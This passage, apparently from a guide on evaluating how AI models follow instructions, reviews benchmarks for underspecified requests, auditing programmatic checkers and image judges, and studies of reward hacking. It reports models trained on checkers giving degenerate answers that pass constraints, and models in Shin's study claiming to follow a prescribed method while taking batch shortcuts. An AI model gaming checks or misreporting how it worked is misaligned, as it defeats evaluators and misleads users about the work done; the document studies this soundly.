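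Agents most often answered without any sign of noticing that something was missing. Sometimes they stated an assumption and carried on, but in three of four conditions scores fell further in these runs than in runs where the agent showed no sign of noticing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, which would make the comparison unfair to stated assumptions. A stated assumption also lets the reader see at once when the report answers the wrong question, but the rubrics gave no credit for that.

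### Requirements that an agent could have found

In these three experiments, much of the missing information was simply gone. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, instead wrote 205 scenarios whose unstated requirements an agent could discover by looking around a simulated iPhone. The scenarios fall into four categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Request | What the user also expects |
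|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts can still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Active projects and files without a backup stay |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward a project's emails to a new vendor | Internal comments on pricing come out first |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up a video call with a grandmother (for a user with impaired vision) | Large text, high contrast and voice guidance |

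In another accessibility scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, with one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. Besides connecting the AirPods, the agent has to switch the phone to mono, so that each earbud plays the full audio, and centre a balance setting that favours the right ear. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the agent must start it again.

The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that in partial failures, agents often had not checked the calendar or the settings, where the information was. Because the agents could not ask questions and the main results cover only the short requests, the results mix failures of interpretation with failures of execution. For example, an agent might fail the AirPods scenario because it never thought of mono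 sound or because it forgot to restart the podcast.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model did badly on it and at least one met every criterion. The first condition makes the set harder than everyday use, so the 48.3% is not an estimate of how often models fail ordinary requests. The second guarantees that the hidden requirements were possible to meet.

*π-BENCH* (2026) separates finding a requirement from carrying it out. Its 100 tasks are for assistants working with five simulated professionals, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. Each task has several hidden intents, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. The agent may meet an intent unprompted, draw it out with a targeted question (which the benchmark labels "inferred", a term that is easy to misread), or leave the user to supply it. GPT-5.4 met 57% of intents unprompted, drew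 out 12% with questions, and left the user to supply 31%. All nine models drew out only 8% to 12% with questions, so they differed mainly in how many they met unprompted.

The *proactivity* score is the share of intents that the agent met unprompted or asked about, averaged over tasks. A separate *completeness* score measures the finished work. By the end of a session the user has supplied whatever the agent failed to find, so completeness is fairly close to a measure of execution. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% on completeness and 43.1% on proactivity, while Seed2.0 Pro scored 52.1% and 58.4%. Averaging the two scores would put these models within three points of each other and hide the fact that Kimi K2.5 is better at doing the work, while Seed2.0 Pro is better at finding out what the user wants.

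### Asking instead of guessing

Most models rarely ask about details missing from a request. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, took 250 complete requests from a commercial assistant and made two vague versions of each. For a request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications, one version replaced "summarise" with "work on" and kept the other details. The vaguer version said only "Help me work on this article". A simulated user supplied a missing detail if the model asked about it. Seven models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones, asked for clarification on between 0.8% and 10.8% of the vague requests.

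With an instruction encouraging questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 47.2% of the vaguest requests, up from 2.0%, but it also did so on 42.8% of the complete requests, which needed none. The instruction made the model ask more often without making it much better at telling vague requests from complete ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for the information each question brought in and the quality of the eventual answer, minus a penalty for each turn. The trained model asked questions on 91.2% of the vaguest requests and only 5.2% of the complete ones. Testing complete requests as well as vague ones reveals this difference, because a model that always asks would score perfectly on vague requests alone.

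Their results also show why testing whether questions help requires a comparison with fully specified requests. They scored how well each answer matched the user's actual requirements from 0 to 1, with penalties for omissions and unsupported assumptions. Training raised this score from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests, and Zhang and colleagues credit the information the model gathered. But the score also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on fully specified requests, where the model hardly asked anything, so about half of the improvement on the vaguest requests may come from better answers in general. On the less vague requests, the score rose by 0.15, slightly less than on fully specified ones, so those figures give no evidence that the questions themselves helped.

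The simulated user was also more helpful than many real ones. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, so the gains are probably an upper bound.

### The objection about mind-reading

The main objection to hiding a specification is that the score rewards models for guessing what its author wanted. The toast is an extreme case because its specification asks for something that could only be about this couple but forbids facts that the sibling did not supply. A model that sees only the nine-word prompt cannot meet both requirements, so its task-level pass rate is zero however well it understands weddings.

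The zero for missing constraints in AM-Bench looks similar. All 20 combinations of model and harness scored zero, which suggests that the agents had little or no indication of which actions were forbidden, though they would also all score zero if they were all careless. The result is still useful to someone who might forget to mention a restriction, because it shows what would happen. But it is a poor measure of how well agents interpret instructions if nothing they could see implied the restriction.

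One reply is to count only *recoverable* requirements. *π-BENCH* defines a hidden intent as recoverable if the agent can infer it from the available evidence, such as files and earlier sessions, or find it out by asking. If the model may not ask, the check should therefore count only requirements it can infer. The model can infer that a toast should be easy to say aloud, since people speak toasts, but not that the couple met on a delayed train. The limit of 100 words is a borderline case. "Short" implies some limit but not that exact number, so a fair version of the check might fail only toasts of more than 200 words.

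Someone still has to decide what a model could have inferred. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts check that each requirement was discoverable and reflected shared expectations rather than the author's quirks, and they kept only scenarios on which everyone agreed. They acknowledge that the scenarios still reflect their own perspectives and may not suit users of other cultures, ages or technical backgrounds. A requirement also tends to seem obvious once someone has pointed it out, so a stricter test would give people the request and its context, ask them what they would expect, and only then show them the specification.

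An evaluator can also test whether hidden intents are recoverable by removing the evidence for them. In *π-BENCH*, removing related earlier sessions lowered three models' proactivity by an average of 9.5 points and their completeness by only 2.5. The agents evidently used those sessions to infer what the user wanted, which they could not have done if the hidden intents were arbitrary.

The evaluator can instead accept several readings. For "a little dimmer", a program could accept any brightness below the starting level that leaves the lamp on. This is fairer to the model, but it no longer tests whether the assistant applies this user's preference for 20%. It also doesn't help with the former fiancé, since no reasonable reading of the sibling's wishes includes him.

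The remaining reply is to give credit for a good question. A model that asks how the couple met has identified what the request lacks, even if it could never have guessed the answer. *π-BENCH* gives a targeted question the same credit as meeting the requirement unprompted, and gives no credit for a generic one such as "anything else?" With equal credit, a model could get full marks for proactivity by asking the user about every detail, so evaluators should report the number of turns and the rate of needless questions alongside the score.

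When the model cannot ask questions, the recoverability rule is the best answer to the objection, because it removes the requirements that make the score unfair. But used alone, it limits the test to expectations that most people share. A toast is personal mostly because of details that only the family knows, and to test for those, the evaluator has to let the model ask about them.

### Consistent answers to unclear requests

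*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that when a model answers a request several times and the answers agree, this is weak evidence that the request is clear. Some coding tools use this kind of agreement to decide when to ask the user a question. Richter and Papadakis gave three coding models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled ten programs per task and grouped those that behaved identically on the test inputs.

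MBPP is a set of 378 beginners' exercises in Python. On its altered versions, all ten programs behaved identically for 50.3% to 73.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of alteration. All ten were wrong in the same way on 10% to 11% of the original tasks and on 23% to 55% of the altered ones.

One of the original exercises asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the tests expected the largest whole number. The program was wrong only in the sense that it did not match the author's intention, so the objection about mind-reading applies to this study too. Claude's reading is arguably more natural, but because it never varied, the answers did not show that another reading existed.

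Sampling more programs per task helps only slowly. With 25 programs per task, between 23.8% and 61.6% of altered MBPP tasks still showed only one behaviour. An evaluator would need about 300 identical results in a row to be 95% confident that any other behaviour has less than a 1% chance of appearing.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks a question only when its sampled programs disagree. GPT-4.1-mini solved 75.8% of the original MBPP tasks, 36.4% of the ambiguous versions, and 51.3% of the ambiguous versions when the tool could ask questions, so the questions recovered 38% of the loss. On 23% of the ambiguous tasks, all the programs agreed on a wrong behaviour, so the tool never asked. On HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, the scores were 84.1%, 71.4% and 82.9%, and questions recovered about 91% of the loss. The HumanEval descriptions contain sample inputs and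 outputs, which make up for some of the missing information.

Ten drafts of the toast that all suit a dinner speech would show that the model assumes a speech by default, but the sibling may still want a text for a card. The drafts will differ in wording even if they share assumptions, so the evaluator should compare whether each one is meant to be spoken or read and whether it teases the couple.

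The table sets out what an evaluator can learn from each design.

| Benchmark design | What its score measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification visible | Execution | Whether the model can work out what a request leaves unsaid |
| Specification hidden, no questions | Execution and guessing together | Which of the two failed, or whether anyone could have guessed |
| Hidden, but only recoverable requirements count | Execution and interpretation together | How the model handles wishes that only the user knows |
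| Hidden, with questions allowed | Execution, guessing and asking together | How the model would do with a less cooperative user |
| Same tasks fully specified, vague, and vague with questions | Execution, the cost of vagueness, and how much asking recovers | Whether the specification matches what real users want |

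## Writing and auditing checks that a program can run

Under the toast's specification, programs check all or part of four requirements: the word "sister", the 100-word limit, the 40-word minimum, and the former fiancé's name. A programmer can write each check in a few lines, but has to settle details the specification doesn't mention.

### What a word counter has to decide

A length checker takes two *parameters*, a relation and a number. For the 100-word maximum, they are "at most" and 100. The program splits the answer into words, counts them, compares the count with the number and returns pass or fail. The same code tests the 40-word minimum with "at least" and 40.

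The result depends on what the program treats as a word. GNU's *What to Count?*, part of a programming tutorial, gives the example of a function named "multiply-by-seven", which a programmer would count as one item. A simple pattern that matches unbroken runs of letters finds three words, because it stops at each hyphen. GNU's *What Constitutes a Word or Symbol?* shows how to widen the pattern. In a toast, "Anna's well-travelled mother-in-law" is three words if the program splits only at spaces, and seven if it also splits at hyphens and apostrophes. The sample toast gets the same result either way, but a toast close to the limit could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

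The evaluator also has to decide which text to count, because a model may begin with "Sure, here's a toast:" or add a title. The limit exists to keep the speech under a minute, so the program should count only what the sibling will say aloud. But it can't reliably tell a title from an opening line, so the simplest solution is to ask the model for only the toast.

Searching for a word is no easier. Suppose the former fiancé's name is Mark. A search that ignores capitals and looks inside longer words will reject "what a remarkable couple". A search for the whole word with a capital M will still reject "Mark my words". The search for "sister" can wrongly accept a toast that mentions only "sisterhood".

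Even with a sound checker, the number used in an instruction can affect the result. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limit in 48 prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of 10. The scores of Qwen3-8B, a small model, varied erratically, and a change from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make it fail many more prompts. Testing one limit per prompt therefore gives only a small sample of how well a model controls length.

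### IFEval

Zhou and colleagues built IFEval out of checks like these. It has 25 types of constraint, including word counts, required and forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. To write its 541 prompts, they attached one to three random constraints to a simple task. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the phrasing, and checked and edited each prompt by hand. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the UK government's version of the benchmark, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections.

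The checker gives each answer a strict and a loose verdict. For the strict one, it tests the answer as written. For the loose one, it tests the original and seven variants, made by removing the formatting asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and the answer passes if any version does. The loose check passes a good toast that comes after "Sure, here's a toast:", but it also passes some bad answers. If a 103-word toast opens with "Good evening, everyone." on its own line, removing that line leaves exactly 100 words, and the toast passes. Zhou and colleagues therefore use loose scores only to supplement strict ones.

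*Prompt-level accuracy* is the task-level pass rate, and *instruction-level accuracy* is the share of all individual constraints met. GPT-4 reached 76.9% prompt-level and 83.6% instruction-level accuracy under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring.

### The arithmetic of several constraints

The task-level pass rate falls quickly as constraints accumulate. If a model meets each of three constraints 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all three 73% of the time:

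0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If a model meets each of *n* independent constraints with probability *p*, it meets all of them with probability *p* to the power *n*. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time would meet all ten constraints in a prompt about 35% of the time. To meet all three constraints in a prompt 90% of the time, a model would have to meet each one about 96.5% of the time. Task-level scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless their prompts have similar numbers of constraints.

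Instructions interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models between one and twenty instructions at once, drawn at random from 22 that a program could check. Each model followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With twenty, the share of instructions met fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. If the instructions had been independent, that share would have stayed at about 96%, although the chance of meeting all twenty would have dropped to about 44%.

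For example, GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions, one of which was to reply in JSON, a strict format for structured data. Following that instruction made it break four others, including the ones requiring a heading and all-lowercase text.

To find such conflicts, Anand and Chattaraj tested all 231 pairs of instructions and compared how often a model met both with what independence would predict:

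interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

A negative value means that the instructions conflict. Fifteen pairs were classed as logically impossible, such as "at most 50 words" with "at least 150 words". About 12% of the remaining pairs also failed significantly more often than predicted. Claude, for example, always followed "exactly five bullet points" and "include a section of assumptions" when each was given alone, but never followed both when they were given together. The bullet checker may be part of the cause, since assumptions written as a list would add to the count.

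The impossible pairs also account for part of the collapse. A set of twenty leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, too few to remove every impossible pair on the researchers' list, so no answer could have met all twenty. Anand and Chattaraj deliberately left contradictions in because real prompts contain them too. Their curve therefore describes performance on prompts that nobody has checked for contradictions better than it describes the limits of models' ability to follow instructions.

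### High scores and new constraints

Recent models score close to the maximum on IFEval. Dong and colleagues measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, and LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, listed the open model Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% in June 2026. These scores could mean that models have learned to follow precise instructions in general, or only the 25 types of instruction in IFEval.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow unfamiliar constraints. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint. They took the requests from real conversations with chatbots and had people check that each constraint suited its request. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%, and the researchers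 concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval.

The gap between the two benchmarks doesn't prove this by itself, because Pyatkin and colleagues chose difficult constraints. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of sentence types is harder than avoiding commas, even for a model trained on neither. Their training experiments are better evidence. They rewarded models for answers that passed the checkers, and varied the numbers in the constraints. For instance, a model trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences would be tested with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training had covered the test range. The wording of the constraints was the same, so part of what the models had learned was tied to particular numbers.

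Training on a wide variety of constraints improves performance on new ones. After training on IFEval's constraint types and 29 others, none of which appear in IFBench, a version of the open model Tülu 3 improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. But its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, many ordinary models prioritize the recipe, while models trained this way tend to prioritize the constraint.

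Scores on IFBench have since risen a lot. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, which reports independent tests, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 58 constraints and their checkers have been public since 2025, so developers can train on them, and a high score is weaker evidence of generalization than it was at first.

### Passing every variant of a prompt

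Another way to detect overfitting is to change the prompts slightly. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ by writing nine variants of each IFEval prompt, so that each group has ten. For a prompt that asks for a blog post on sleep of at least 400 words, one variant rewords the request, another adds a harmless instruction about paragraph spacing, and another asks for around 450 words. Their measure, *reliable@k*, gives credit for a group only if the model passes every prompt in it:

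reliable@k = 1 if the answers to all k prompts pass, and 0 otherwise

The benchmark's score is the average over all 541 groups. GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, scored 95.9% on the original prompts and 78.4% on groups of ten, a relative fall of 18.3%. Rewording caused only part of this fall. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of the groups that contained just the original and three rewordings, 88.7% when the variants changed the constraint or task, and 86.5% when they added an instruction.

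Some fall is also inevitable, because passing ten prompts is harder than passing one. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures were concentrated in the same groups. Repeated attempts at the same prompts show that randomness alone doesn't explain the fall. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of the original prompts on one attempt and 85.6% on all ten attempts, but it passed all ten variants in only 71.0% of groups.

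### Four kinds of flaw in IFEval

When a model fails a prompt, the prompt or the checker may be at fault. Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval and found four kinds of flaws. The last column of the table shows how each could occur with the toast.

| Flaw | Example from IFEval | Equivalent for the toast |
|---|---|---|
| The checker can't test what the prompt asks | The prompt wants the "#" character at least four times, but the program counts only the letters a to z | The search for "Mark" rejects "remarkable" |
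| The parameters contradict the prompt | The prompt wants the letter "o" at least six times, but the program requires fewer than six | The prompt says "at most 100 words", but the program requires at least 100 |
| The prompt has a typing error | The prompt asks for six asterisks as a separator and then shows seven | The prompt says "at most 10 words" instead of 100 |
| The constraints are incompatible | The model must repeat a request that contains commas, and must not use commas | The toast must quote a 120-word poem in full and stay within 100 words |

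The corrections they list affect 49 of the 541 prompts. In 29 cases, the checker for all-capital or all-lowercase text was written for English answers, but the prompt didn't require English. Most models answer an English prompt in English, so these flaws probably lowered scores only slightly. The contradictions are more serious, because models lose points for following the instructions. Flaws also matter more as scores rise. When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5 after making the corrections, it scored 95.9%, failing only about 22 prompts. Without the corrections, flaws in the benchmark might have caused a large share of its failures.

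Manual review doesn't catch every problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined RewardBench 2, a test for reward models that contains some answers with IFBench constraints. The benchmark's makers had used checkers and then verified each example by hand. One prompt requires the word "aside" in the 15th sentence. The answer labelled correct has the word in the fifth of its additional notes, while an answer labelled wrong has it in what is arguably the 15th sentence. A program can't check this constraint until someone decides whether headings and list items count as sentences.

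### How to audit a checker

An evaluator can find most of these mistakes by labelling answers by hand, giving the checker deliberately wrong answers, and making sure each task has a solution.

The person labelling the answers should not see the program's verdicts, since it is easy to agree with a verdict you have already seen. Anand and Chattaraj collected about 500 blind labels for 19 of their checkers. Eighteen checkers matched the labels every time. The other, which looked for at least two named sources, matched 80% of the time because it wrongly rejected three of 15 answers. The audit also exposed a bug in the check for a title of at most ten words. When an answer began with a line of formatting code, the program treated that line as a short title. Anand and Chattaraj fixed the bug and rescored the saved answers. An earlier pilot audit had led them to ignore cosmetic differences, such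 as the type of bullet, which changed 8.0% of verdicts.

Perfect agreement is limited evidence of accuracy because each checker had only 15 to 31 labels. A checker that matches all 15 labels could still have a true error rate as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. With 31 matches, the limit is about 9%. Labels are most useful when they cover cases near the boundary between passing and failing, because any program can catch clear failures, such as a 300-word toast that far exceeds its word limit.

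Ordinary answers may never trigger a bug in a check, so the evaluator should also write some wrong ones on purpose. For the toast, these would include one with 101 words, one with 39, and one that calls the former fiancé by a nickname. Correct answers that look suspicious, such as a toast of exactly 100 words, are worth adding too.

Software testers call the automated version of this *fuzzing*. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applied it to checkers that developers use to reward models during training. Ray wrote pairs of checkers, one with realistic bugs and one strict, and gave both the same generated answers. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts:

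false-positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

| Task | Checker with bugs | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic answers | 83.2% | 0% |
| Commands in JSON | 86.9% | 0% |
| Short programs | 55.7% | 0% |

These rates show how much a short, plausible mistake can let through, but not how common bugs are, because Ray planted the bugs and designed the answers to trigger them. The arithmetic checker, for example, accepted an answer if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Requiring a marked final answer cut its false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical comparison then removed the remaining false positives. A programmer who tries the fixes one at a time can see which are worth keeping.

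Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer. Whether accepting them was a mistake depends on what the prompt asked for. Another, built on the mathematics library SymPy, accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. The tool jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but it couldn't read any of them. Reports of a checker's false-positive rate should therefore include the share of answers it could read and the share of correct answers it rejected.

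The remaining test is whether a capable model could solve the task from the prompt alone. The simplest proof is a single answer that passes every check. The sample toast shows that the four programmed requirements are compatible. Dong and colleagues give an example of requirements that aren't, a text with more than ten sentences and fewer than eight words. For a large benchmark, they had GPT-5-mini read each prompt together with the checker's code and parameters. It caught 898 of 900 prompts in which they had planted errors. Pyatkin and colleagues avoided many contradictions in their training prompts by keeping a list of constraints that can't appear together.

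### Checking images with an object detector

Before a program can check an image against a prompt, it needs another model to identify what the image shows. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses an object detector, a model that finds objects of known types and draws a box around each. Its 553 prompts follow templates such as "a photo of three wine glasses" and test for the presence, number, colour or relative position of objects.

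To check the glasses, the program runs the detector, keeps the wine glasses detected with high confidence, and checks whether there are three. It checks positions by comparing the centres of the bounding boxes. To check colours, it cuts out each object, replaces the background with grey, and has another model choose the best match from a list of colours. The image passes only if every element is right. If it fails, the program gives a reason, such as a wrong count.

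To test GenEval against human judgement, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations of 1,200 images. GenEval's verdicts matched people's 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval's verdict matched theirs 91% of the time. Some errors arose because the object detector could merge overlapping objects into one, as it might with three glasses clinking in a toast. The detector was also less reliable on clip art, and holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check.

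These agreement figures apply to images from 2023. A word counter works equally well on any model's text, but a detector may do worse on images unlike those it was trained on. An automated image test needs prompts that are hard for the image model but easy for the model judging the result. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a fixed judge eventually fails to keep up with newer image models, so its verdicts move away from human judgement, a problem they call "benchmark drift".

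*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making images follow prompts more closely, indicates how large the problem has become. The original GenEval checker failed 227 of its images, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of those (83.7%) met the request. The audit is limited because GPT-5.5 is also an AI judge and didn't check the images that had passed, some of which the checker may have wrongly accepted. But if even half of those 190 judgements are right, the old checker is wrong about a large share of the images it rejects. Evaluators who use a detector should therefore repeat the blind labelling with images from each new generation of models.

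## Finding answers that pass the checks but fail the request

The word "sister" repeated forty times passes every programmed check in the toast's specification. It includes the required word, is between 40 and 100 words long and leaves out the former fiancé's name. The programs have no bugs, but none of them tests whether the text is a toast. A person is unlikely to write this, but a model trained to pass such checks might write something similar.

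### Two scores for the same answer

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) looked for answers from leading models that pass the checks but fail the request. It used IFBench, which adds checkable constraints to real requests, and gave every answer two scores. *Constraint satisfaction* is the task-level pass rate on the programmed checks. *Response quality* is a rating from 1 to 10 of how well the text answers the request, based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. This rating is averaged across three AI judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), so it depends on how reliable they are. The judges' instructions also mention conformity to constraints, so the two scores overlap somewhat.

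Models with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores. To test whether those models were just worse at answering questions, Yoon and colleagues also gave models the same requests without the constraints. All the models in this comparison answered the unconstrained requests well. Adding the constraints lowered their quality scores, and the models with the highest constraint scores lost the most.

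DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, answered one request with a full explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. A ranking based only on constraint scores, such as Artificial Analysis's, counts that answer as a success.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable. A model that ignores a difficult constraint can write its usual answer and lose no quality, so models that try harder to comply will tend to lose more. Some constraints also rule out the best answers. A limit of 100 words excludes the four-minute tribute, but the sibling asked for something short and should accept that loss. Comparing models therefore can't show how much of the lost quality comes from answers like DeepSeek's. Yoon and colleagues' training experiments give better evidence.

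### Training on checkers

When developers train a model on checkers, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the checkers score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the method Yoon and colleagues studied, the reward is the share of the prompt's constraints that the answer meets, so forty repetitions of "sister" would earn the full reward. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The CoastRunners boat that circled for points is a well-known case.

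Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what this reward omits. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y the answer. Training should favour answers that are probable given both the request and the constraints:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first factor, p(c | x, y), is the probability that the answer meets the constraints. The second, p(y | x), is how likely the answer would be if someone had made only the request. The denominator is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is best. After taking logarithms, the best answer is the one that maximises

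log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x)

The checkers' reward is a proxy for the first term and omits the second. A response that repeats "sister" forty times scores as high as possible on the first term but very low on the second, because almost nobody would answer a request for a wedding toast that way.

Yoon and colleagues trained small open models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) in five configurations, using prompts with one to five constraints each. The table shows the average results on IFBench, including those for CALIF, the researchers' own correction. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge of quality in these experiments.

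| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Checker reward with CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on checkers alone raised constraint satisfaction by 18 points and cut quality by about a third. Where a model had failed the checks before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points on average. Some of that loss may have come from obeying a constraint the model had previously ignored. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had passed both times. New compliance can't explain that loss, so the models had learned to give worse answers even where they could already comply.

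One prompt asked for an explanation of some Python code and banned using any word more than five times. The original model explained the code in three sentences, passed the check and scored 7 for quality. After training on checkers, the model answered only "config", which also passed but scored 1. Another prompt asked for a list defining four musical forms, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model used the right markers but listed only the names of the forms.

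Constraints on individual words were hardest for the original models. Constraint scores rose the most on these prompts, but quality also fell the most. Answers became much shorter, and a one-word answer easily avoids repetition.

The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers. This evidence is weaker because the training also covered other tasks, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to the researchers' own experiments.

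### Adding the request back to the reward

The obvious correction is to reward answers that are likely given the request alone. A language model can calculate this itself because it assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. The measure is the average log-probability per token under the original model, with the request but not the constraints in its prompt.

When Yoon and colleagues added this measure to the reward for their smallest model, the model learned to repeat itself, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is highly predictable. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with the checkers alone.

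CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) instead rewards likelihood within limits. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints. The likelihood of the first answer, given the request alone, sets a lower limit, and the likelihood of the second sets an upper limit. During training, the reward for a new answer depends on where its likelihood falls:

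| Likelihood given the request alone | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower limit | Share of constraints met |
| Between the limits | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if the answer meets at least one |
| Above the upper limit | Zero |

The lower limit withholds the bonus from answers that fit the request less well than the model's original attempt. The upper limit removes the incentive for repetition. If the lower limit comes out above the upper one, there is no bonus, and only answers above the upper limit lose their reward. With both limits, the smallest model's quality score was 4.01. It fell to 3.51 without the upper limit and to 2.16 without the lower one.

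CALIF preserved the original models' quality but kept only about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction. That loss is acceptable if the missing gains came mostly from answers like "config". Models trained with CALIF also improved on other benchmarks, whose rubrics cover more than the training constraints. They beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on checkers alone did so in 14.

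A standard alternative for protecting quality is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to restore quality left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above the original 22.22%. Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to answers that an AI judge rated above average. This produced higher quality than CALIF in three of four comparisons, but constraint satisfaction was always lower. The quality comparison favours the judge-based method because its reward and the final evaluation used the same instructions for rating quality.

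CALIF's main weakness is that it treats the original model's answers as a good standard. The original models averaged only 4.51 out of 10, so matching their quality still produces mediocre answers. Yoon and colleagues did not try the method on models as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also shows the problem.

### Instructions about method

A good answer may not show whether the model followed instructions about how to produce it. Suppose the sibling gives an AI agent fifty notes from relatives and asks it to open each one separately before writing a toast. A good toast might draw on only two of the notes, so the guests couldn't tell whether the agent had opened the rest.

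Shin tested this situation with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The models had to examine 50 files individually but also had a tool that could process them in a batch. The software recorded every action in a log, which Shin compared with what the models said:

compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model says it will comply − share in which it does

With the default wording ("check these files"), none of the 60 sessions followed the method. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions, then used a shortcut in every one. Compliance depended heavily on wording. When the instruction explicitly said not to read files in a batch, four of the six models complied in 90% to 100% of cases, but Llama 3.3 70B complied in 10% and GPT-4o never did. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from zero to about 75%.

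Compliance also varied by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to. When told to find and mask personal information before analysing a document, they did so only 4% of the time, although they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards the text people see, which includes the reasons but not the order of the work. This explanation fits the results, but Shin did not test it by varying the reward in training. Shin also claims to prove that such gaps are inevitable when the reward depends only on text. The proof shows only that they are possible, because a model can earn the highest reward without following the method.

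If two sessions produce the same text by different methods, no judge can distinguish them from the text, however carefully they read it. Shin asked nine people to judge from the text alone whether models had followed the instructions, and the majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the models had. AI judges given the same text chose the right category out of three 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. Programs that read the session log were right at least 95% of the time.

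An evaluator can learn a little more from the answer by planting an error in one of the files. If the model reports the error, it has processed that file, but it might have processed the files in a batch. The evaluator needs the log to check whether the model opened each file separately.

### Code that passes its tests

A practical standard for code is whether a project's maintainers would accept it. METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared this standard with automated tests. METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and the agent's code passed the tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project's main code.

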